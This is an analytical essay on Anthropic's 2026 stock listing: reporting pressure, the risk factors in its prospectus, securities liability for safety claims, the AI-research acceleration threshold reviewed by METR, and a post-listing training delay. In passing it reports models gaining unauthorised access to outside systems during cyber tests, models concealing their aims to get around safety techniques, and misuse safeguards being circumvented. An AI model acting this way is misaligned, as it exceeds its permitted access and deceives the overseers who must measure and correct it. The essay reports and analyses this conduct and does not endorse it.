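Economists usually say that managers give up long-term value for a better quarter because they fear that shareholders or a buyer will replace them if the price falls, or because they are about to sell shares of their own. Anthropic's founders have little reason to fear being replaced. In Bernstein's study, the decline in innovation was smaller at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to remove, which is some evidence that job security helps. At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei chairs the board and her brother is chief executive.

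The second reason, that executives want a high share price when they sell their own shares, applies even when founders control the company. *Equity Vesting and Investment*, by Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017), found that growth in research spending and other investment was lower in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares vested, meaning they became free to sell. The companies had set the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect business conditions in those quarters. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their equity to charity, which weakens this motive but does not remove it.

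Google is a closer example than most of the companies in these studies. When it listed in 2004, its founders kept control through extra votes and told investors that they would not give quarterly earnings forecasts. Analysts made their own forecasts, and when Google first missed them in early 2006, its shares fell about 7% the next day. The founders stayed in charge and kept funding projects with no early prospect of profit, which was easy because the advertising business was extremely profitable. Anthropic has similar voting control, but it does not yet have comparable profits to fund such projects.

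Economists also look for companies that invest too little, whereas Anthropic's investors want it to build more computing capacity and release better models sooner. The fear at Anthropic is a shift away from safety work, which figures on investment and patents would not reveal. The research on activist investors has the same limitation. Research on quarterly reporting supports the general idea that people respond to a share price, but it cannot be used to predict how a listed AI company will divide its effort between speed and care.

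Quarterly reporting probably adds less pressure than computing bills and competition do. Anthropic faced both before it listed, and OpenAI faces them without being listed. Of the listing's effects, the one on staff deserves the most attention, because it does not depend on votes and Bernstein's evidence for it is fairly strong.

### The proposal for half-yearly reports

In September 2025, President Trump recommended that American companies no longer have to report every quarter. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, fast-tracked the idea as part of a plan to "make IPOs great again", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). The agency published its proposal on 5 May 2026. Quarterly reporting would remain the default, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026).

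The Investment Adviser Association, the CFA Institute (which certifies investment professionals) and the CFP Board (which certifies financial planners) warned that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). According to Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), the SEC received more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed. Keep It Quarterly is a campaign that asked people to send comments, so the percentage is a poor guide to what investors in general think.

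Atkins replied that companies could still choose to publish quarterly results, hold calls with analysts and give forecasts. According to 中财网's *SEC主席力挺半年报可选方案 称可减轻企业披露负担* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, his main example was a biotechnology company that has no revenue to report during the years it waits for a drug's approval. The article described the rule as likely to pass because Republicans control the commission. The rule was still a proposal in late November.

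Atkins's example does not fit Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled in one quarter. If the company had been listed all year and reported every six months, investors would have learned in the summer that its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half. They would have had no official figures on the slowdown until early 2027. People inside the company would have known about it for months, which is the kind of advantage that worries opponents of the rule.

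Longer reporting periods would make a short delay less conspicuous. The $0.9 billion in the example above is about 5% of one quarter's revenue but under 3% of a half-year's, and a model released a month late would more often arrive in the period originally planned. This might help a board that wanted more testing. But the shares would still trade every day, and analysts would still estimate each quarter's results. The British experience suggests that most companies would keep reporting quarterly, partly because they do not want to lose analysts' coverage.

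Anthropic does not appear to have announced whether it would use the half-yearly option or whether it will give investors forecasts. It can already choose not to give forecasts, since American law does not require them. A company that gives no forecasts can delay a product without missing a target it set itself, but analysts can still set targets for it, as Google found.

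## What Anthropic's prospectus says about safety and what it is liable for

Anthropic had to describe its risks in a prospectus before it could sell shares to the public. It had written about the dangers of AI for years in essays and safety reports, but few outsiders could have sued over a misleading sentence in those. Anyone who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained an important falsehood and the shares fall below the offer price.

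### What Anthropic told investors about its models

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 pages of Anthropic's 335-page filing are risk factors, the section on what could hurt an investment. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Many of the risks concern ordinary matters such as keeping staff and securing enough computing power.

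The most quoted sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and goes on to describe the possibility that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

Anthropic was more specific about misaligned models, meaning models whose aims differ from what their developers intended. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Claude models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques,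 partly by concealing their aims, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also doubted that even the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

Some of the risks had already materialised. Mills recounts that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also conceded that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

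Anthropic acknowledged that its business depends on building the most capable models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. The notice of the balancing duty on the prospectus cover also protects the company, because investors who have read it will find it hard to argue later that a costly safety decision surprised them.

### Whether the filing plays down the danger

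Journalists found these risk factors extraordinary, but Mowshowitz thought they were too mild. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He said the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. He thought it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

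Both reactions make sense. No other large company has warned buyers of its shares about the end of humanity, but the warning is milder than Dario Amodei's own public statements. He has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The prospectus's sentence on existential risk gives no estimate, and it attributes the worry to unnamed people inside and outside the company rather than to Amodei, who signed the filing as chief executive.

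Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, published before the filing, asked how the lawyers would handle such a risk factor. A researcher had just left Anthropic, accusing AI labs of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague had put the odds of extinction above 10%. The State of AI, a website, predicted in September that the lawyers would put these fears in more conventional terms. It pointed out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is a financial loss, and that a filing that played down the danger would contradict what a senior alignment researcher at the company had said publicly.

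Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, also objects that the filing covers the dangers to shareholders at length and those to everyone else only briefly. He proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public. The omission follows from the document's purpose. A catastrophe belongs in the risk factors because it would hurt Anthropic's business, which is why so many of the warnings end with harm to the company's reputation or results.

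Mowshowitz's point about bearing costs applies most clearly to slowing down. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of the most advanced AI, or "pacing the frontier" as he calls it. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if its competitors did too. That is consistent with Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to thresholds of model capability. The policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

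Anthropic therefore did not weaken its written policy to suit investors, though the policy is much less demanding than the essay's urgency might suggest. It announced a delay to its own training soon after the listing. Promising little and then doing more leaves a company in a stronger position in court than the reverse, so a cautious filing is only weak evidence of what the founders are willing to do.

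### The Pentagon dispute as a cost of principle

The dispute with the Pentagon is the filing's best example of a principle that had already cost Anthropic money. The company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which marks a supplier as a danger to national security.

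A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In a parallel case in September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

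Here Anthropic showed it was willing to give up revenue, which Mowshowitz's criticism does not account for. It had lost government business and told investors it might lose more, and they still bought the shares. But the refusal came nine months before the listing, when Anthropic had no public shareholders who could object. It also applied only to some uses of a model, which the company could still sell to everyone else. Withholding a model on safety grounds would mean giving up all the revenue from it.

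### Liability for a false prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. A buyer who sues must show that the statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The buyer does not have to show that the company was careless or meant to deceive. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called a company's liability under this section "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

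Directors, the executives who signed and the underwriters are liable too, but they have a defense if they can show that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe what they signed. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus listed 22 underwriters, according to Rijo. Their lawyers had a strong incentive to question the company about its safety record before the sale, and that incentive probably did more to make the prospectus accurate than any later lawsuit will. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not sign as directors, so they do not face this liability.

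Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price of $83. If a court valued them at $60 when investors sued, the loss would be $23 a share, or about $26 billion for all 1.127 billion shares in the public offering. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, caused part of the loss. If the false statement caused only a tenth of the fall, Anthropic would owe about $2.6 billion. By comparison, investors in the energy company Enron recovered about $7.2 billion after its collapse, the largest total in an American securities class action.

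Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), where the company's registered and unregistered shares had traded together from the first day. In most IPOs existing holders cannot sell for several months, so until then every share on the market must have come from the offering. Anthropic let staff sell some of their shares on the first day, so people who bought on the exchange that day may struggle to trace theirs. Those who bought directly from the underwriters can do so easily.

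### Liability for fraud after the listing

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, covers a much wider range of statements, including an essay by Amodei, a safety report or an interview answer, if investors would consider it important. Anyone who bought or sold shares can sue, not only buyers in the offering. But they must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Their complaint must also give strong evidence of that knowledge or recklessness, usually before they can demand internal documents.

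The two laws also treat forecasts differently. Since 1995 listed companies have had a safe harbour, a rule that protects a forecast from private lawsuits if the company clearly labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings because investors have no public record against which to check a new company's predictions. Judges can still take warnings in a prospectus into account, but Anthropic had less protection for its forecasts in November than it will have in its next quarterly report.

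### Opinions, silence and risks that have already happened

Much of what an AI company says about safety is opinion. In the leading case on opinions, *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had told investors it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later sued over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion, such as that its own lawyers disagreed. Anthropic could therefore be liable if it told investors it believed a model was safe without mentioning that its testers had advised the opposite.

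Under Rule 10b-5, saying nothing about a risk is safer for a company than describing it misleadingly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company that owned oil storage tanks had not told investors that a coming limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened its business. Its shares fell about 41% when it reported a drop in storage contracts. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even if a regulation required the disclosure. Section 11 is stricter because it expressly covers the omission of facts that the rules required a company to include.

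Companies get into more trouble when they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors in early 2017 that improper access to users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on many of its users. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let investors sue over the warning, even though the harm to Facebook's business had not yet appeared when the company gave it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling still binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. That gives Anthropic a practical reason to use the words "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

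### BP's safety promises before Deepwater Horizon

An explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. BP promised to reform and spent the next few years telling investors about a new company-wide system for managing safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP had leased from a contractor, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. BP's shares lost about half their value in two months, and investors sued under Rule 10b-5.

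Judge Keith Ellison in Houston dismissed claims based on BP's general assurances and aspirations, which courts expect investors to discount. He allowed claims based on more specific statements about how far BP had carried out its reforms and which operations the new system covered. The investors alleged that the system did not cover rigs hired from contractors, including Deepwater Horizon.

They still could not sue as a group over the statements BP made before the explosion. They argued that they had unknowingly bought shares in a riskier company. The judge, and later an appeals court, found that the group would mix people who would have bought the shares anyway with people who would not. BP did pay $525 million to the SEC in 2012 and $175 million in 2016 to settle with investors who had bought after the explosion. Both payments concerned its low estimates of how much oil was leaking, which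 engineers could check.

The table applies these cases to invented statements by an AI company.

| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Safety is at the heart of everything we do | Too general to support a claim |
| We test every model for weapons risks before release | Misleading if the company skipped a test |
| We believe our safeguards are adequate | Misleading if the company did not believe it, or left out serious contrary findings |
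| A model could break into outside systems, when one already has | Misleading, under the Facebook ruling |
| No mention of a failed safety test | Often lawful, unless a rule required disclosure or it makes another statement misleading |

Each row applies only if investors would have cared about the statement and lost money because of it. A promise about the future is harder to challenge than a claim about the past. If the company promises to test every model and later changes its mind, investors would have to show that it never meant to keep the promise, or that it kept claiming to run the tests after it had stopped.

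### The research threshold, August to November 2026

One disclosure in the filing shows how these rules may have worked in practice. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one of the two ways to meet it is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think this is close.

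The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve. The new pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest it had sustained without that help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because they may still have to wait for computing power or try ideas that fail.

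METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had been checking Anthropic's claims for months. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic published the second risk report on 14 August, according to the technical blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In the 186-page report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. METR instead reviewed parts of it under an agreement with the company.

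The public and private versions of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, differed on whether the speed-up from AI had reached the threshold of a factor of 2. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

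| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | METR begins its review, with access to internal data | METR |
| 14 August | The risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of two | The public, without the doubts in the private version |
| 26 October | The first public filing warns that Anthropic may not spot an acceleration in time | Investors |
| 2 November | The first amendment says it had missed one before, and may soon meet the threshold | Investors |
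| 5 November | METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled | The public, without most of the evidence |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its newest model does not meet the threshold by itself, but is uncertain | Readers of the model's safety documentation |
| 10 November | The second amendment says Anthropic has met the threshold | Investors, as the roadshow opens |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices the shares | |

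METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, because figures in the private one implied a factor of 1.97. The public report's "less than 2" is accurate but not very informative. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

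The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers more recent progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal results, staffing and computing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores showed that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

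Readers could not check most of this, because Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is credible, because it could also have redacted or vetoed an October review of a different part of the August report but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It seems to have been protecting its research methods more than avoiding criticism, though both would help the share price.

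On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment. Four days later, Anthropic announced the determination in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), basing it on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the registration statement appears to have been the first public disclosure.

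### How the law applied to that disclosure

The change between 26 October and 2 November closely follows the Facebook ruling. Anthropic first warned that it might not notice faster progress until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. If it had kept the original wording until the sale, investors could have argued that it was presenting a past failure as hypothetical. Anthropic fixed the problem in time, because a court tests the text in force when the sale begins.

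Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold could have caused similar trouble. Once Anthropic expected the doubling, it had met its own definition, and leaving "may" in the prospectus would have been misleading. A private company could have waited until its next risk report to disclose this. This is probably the best evidence that securities law made a safety disclosure earlier or clearer, but METR's publication on 5 November would have put pressure on Anthropic anyway. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work, so it presumably knew most of what METR would publish before filing the first amendment.

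The determination is still hard to test. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The statement rests on expectations, but the safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not cover it because it appeared in an IPO filing. Under *Omnicare*, the company must believe the statement and must not hide important doubts about it. But investors would need the redacted forecasts to show that Anthropic had hidden such doubts, and omitting the forecasts is probably lawful.

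The August report is in theory a stronger basis for a legal claim, because Anthropic left a written doubt out of the public version. However, the report was not part of the registration statement, so only Rule 10b-5 could apply to it. METR had also corrected the impression the report gave before the public could buy shares.

A larger obstacle is that faster research is good news for many investors. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Investors who underestimated the acceleration in August would, if anything, have undervalued the company, and they would not have lost money by buying shares for less than they were worth. People worried about losing control of AI had the most reason to object, but securities law gives them no claim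 unless they also lost money on the shares. The law is much more effective against a company that exaggerates its safeguards than against one that understates how fast its research is moving.

### Whether liability makes safety claims more honest or more vague

Gadinis expects listing to bring out more information, and the filing offers some support for that view. In the filing, which its chief executive signed, Anthropic described unauthorised access by four models, admitted that people had got round its safeguards and corrected its account of the acceleration. Ortutay quotes Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praising American markets for requiring companies to set out such risks clearly.

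Listing also makes incidents harder to hide. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and the company needs procedures to bring important information to their attention. A safety team that discovers a serious failure therefore has a formal reason to report it upward. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud. This protection now covers a researcher who reports a belief that Anthropic is misleading investors about a model, but not one who reports only a belief that the model is dangerous.

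The argument for the opposite effect starts with BP, whose investors could pursue a case over specific claims about its safety system but not over general assurances. A careful lawyer will therefore prefer general assurances. A plaintiff can check whether a company kept a dangerous model in testing for 90 days as promised more easily than whether it took safety seriously. The same lawyer might worry about researchers who publicly estimate the odds of extinction, because their statements could help show that the company knew more than it told investors. Even if Anthropic silenced no one, staff who own shares and fear being quoted in a lawsuit may choose to say less.

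So far there is more evidence that Anthropic describes danger in detached language than that listing made it withdraw a promise. Anthropic published the policy containing the words "we cannot commit" before its filing became public, and competition explains those words equally well. The plans attached to the research threshold are fairly specific. Anthropic says it will record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and models. It also aims to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty schemes combined. If it later reports having done these things, investors can hold it to that report, much as BP's investors tried to hold BP to its own.

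As a result, Anthropic will probably describe the past more accurately and make fewer firm promises. The accuracy would help outsiders understand incidents, but anyone relying on Anthropic's commitment to stop before a dangerous step would be worse off overall. The pressure for accuracy will also weaken, because Section 11 applies to share offerings and Anthropic has enough money to avoid another one for some time. Its next full account of the research threshold may come in the annual report due by the end of March 2027. For that report, the safe harbour will cover its forecasts, and investors who sue will generally have to prove fraud.

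## The training delay announced after the listing

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model for safety reasons. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. He announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel to his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

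### What Anthropic announced

The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of making a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

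Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the other steps. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. This delayed some launches. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

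Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

Most of these measures are easy to reverse. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment that might be extended, and described the measures together as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Only the staff transfers sound lasting, because the people already moved are to stay in their new jobs indefinitely.

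Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that all the current models stayed on sale, including two released on 9 November. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expected it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

### What buyers of the shares could have known

In its first public filing, on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a training delay of more than a month, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the weights. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow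 its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth.

This is probably the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Both accounts concern the pretraining of a new generation and give protection of the weights as a reason, and the reported lengths, six weeks and more than a month, are compatible. But the passage, as EconoTimes reports it, seems to describe a delay that had already happened, whereas the one in the essay only began in November. The passage also doesn't mention alignment. Anthropic may have decided in October to postpone a run planned for November and described the decision in the past tense. If the delays were separate, Anthropic postponed two large training runs within a few months, which would make its caution more impressive.

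Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, called the announcement Anthropic's first major public decision about releasing a model since the listing. Anthropic was listed when it announced the delay, but if there was only one delay, it had chosen it by 26 October, more than three weeks before the public could buy shares. Dozens of the staff had also moved before then or soon after.

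It is less clear when the pause on releases began or whether it has ended. Constantin describes it as still in force, while Rojas writes of it in the past tense. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, so the pause had ended by then, had not yet started, or allowed exceptions.

A careful buyer at $83 could therefore have known that Anthropic had delayed a frontier model for over a month for security reasons, and that it might take similar steps again at shareholders' expense. Coverage of the prospectus did not mention a January start, a possible extension, the 14-day wait or the transfer of another 100 people. The 14-day wait is the clearest example of a new restriction that shareholders learned about only after buying.

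Those buyers have little basis for a complaint under securities law. "More than a month" accurately, if vaguely, described a six-week delay, and the shares closed well above the offer price on the day the buyers learned the rest.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the essay appeared, by Nolan's account. They kept rising and closed at $106.45, up $14.57 or 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This was their highest close since the listing, but below the first trade of $111.50.

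The shares had begun to recover before the essay was published. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 in the previous week, 11% below the offer price. The shares then rose 10.98% on Friday 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The table's closing prices for 25 and 27 November are calculated from the reported gains.

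| Date | Price | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | −8.5% |
| Week of 23 November, lowest price | $73.85 | |
| 25 November, close | about $82.79 | |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | +11.0% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +15.9% |

The shares gained roughly $24 over the last two trading days, about $9 of it before Amodei published anything. Some buyers probably just thought the shares were cheap below their offer price. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean market report, mentions both such bargain hunting and the view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

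Other news was also moving technology shares. Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. 정 also cites a Reuters report that the company had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in four cybersecurity companies rose 8% to 12% that day, which suggests many investors took the story seriously. It gave those who believed it a reason to think more highly of Anthropic's models, and so to buy its shares, whatever they thought of the delay.

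The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45%, and the Philadelphia index of chip companies gained 2.74%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4%. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a large improvement in its Gemini models the day before the essay. Alphabet's gain is odd if investors were rewarding Anthropic for restraint, because Alphabet is a competitor that had just promoted the self-improvement Anthropic was trying to slow. But Alphabet owns Anthropic stock, so part of its gain may reflect Anthropic's.

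### Why the rise does not show that investors reward caution

Economists measure an announcement's effect on a share price by checking whether the day's movement was unusual, given how the share normally moves with the market. Estimating that normal pattern usually takes months of trading data, and Anthropic had traded for only six days before 30 November. Subtracting the Nasdaq's gain leaves a move of about 14 percentage points. That is large, but the shares had already had one-day moves of 8.5% and 11% without any comparable announcement about safety.

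A longer trading history would not separate the essay's effect on the share price from that of the encryption story. American exchanges had been closed since Friday afternoon, so investors reacted to the weekend's rumours and Monday's essay at the same opening. Minute-by-minute prices can sometimes isolate the effect of an announcement made during the trading day, but not of one made before the market opens.

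Even if the essay caused the whole rise, investors may have liked something in it other than caution. Those who had read the prospectus already knew of a delay and may have been relieved to learn that it might end in January. Amodei also asked Congress for a law imposing a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would slow Anthropic's competitors. Later that day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing limits of their own, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Slowing down hurts a company less if its rivals slow down too. Some investors may also have reasoned that a company worried enough about its next model to postpone it must expect the model to be very powerful.

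The share price is weak evidence against the fear that investors would punish any delay to a frontier model. Shareholders heard that the next model would be late and that senior researchers were leaving the teams that build models, and the shares did not collapse. But without the encryption story, the shares might have risen less, or fallen.

### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expected a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low.

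The estimate is small because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods in December and use what they find when the run starts in January. On Lifland's figures, the company loses about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that research would recover far from all of the delay. The two may differ because Amodei was writing about the schedule for one model, while Lifland was estimating when AI reaches a dangerous level, which depends on research as well as on any single run.

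The waiting period should matter more, because it applies again each time Anthropic advances the frontier. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table shows their results alongside Lifland's.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
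|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI does all AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI does all AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
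| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The total delay over several generations of models is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait also depend on Anthropic keeping the rule throughout the period of fastest progress, but the company has promised only an experiment.

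In September, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain less time than that. Anthropic's own delay is 14 days.

These figures are all imprecise. Lifland describes wide ranges around the medians for the longer wait, and the second set of estimates relies on the same model, so it is not an independent check. The forecasters also expect very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI good enough to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. People who expect slower progress may consider a six-week delay less urgent, but they would have no particular reason to think it achieves more.

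The length of the delay is also a poor measure of the security work. If a foreign intelligence service could have stolen the new weights in November and can't in January, the postponement was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. Constantin reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but the number alone is weak evidence that a capable thief would now fail.

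### The critics and Anthropic's reply

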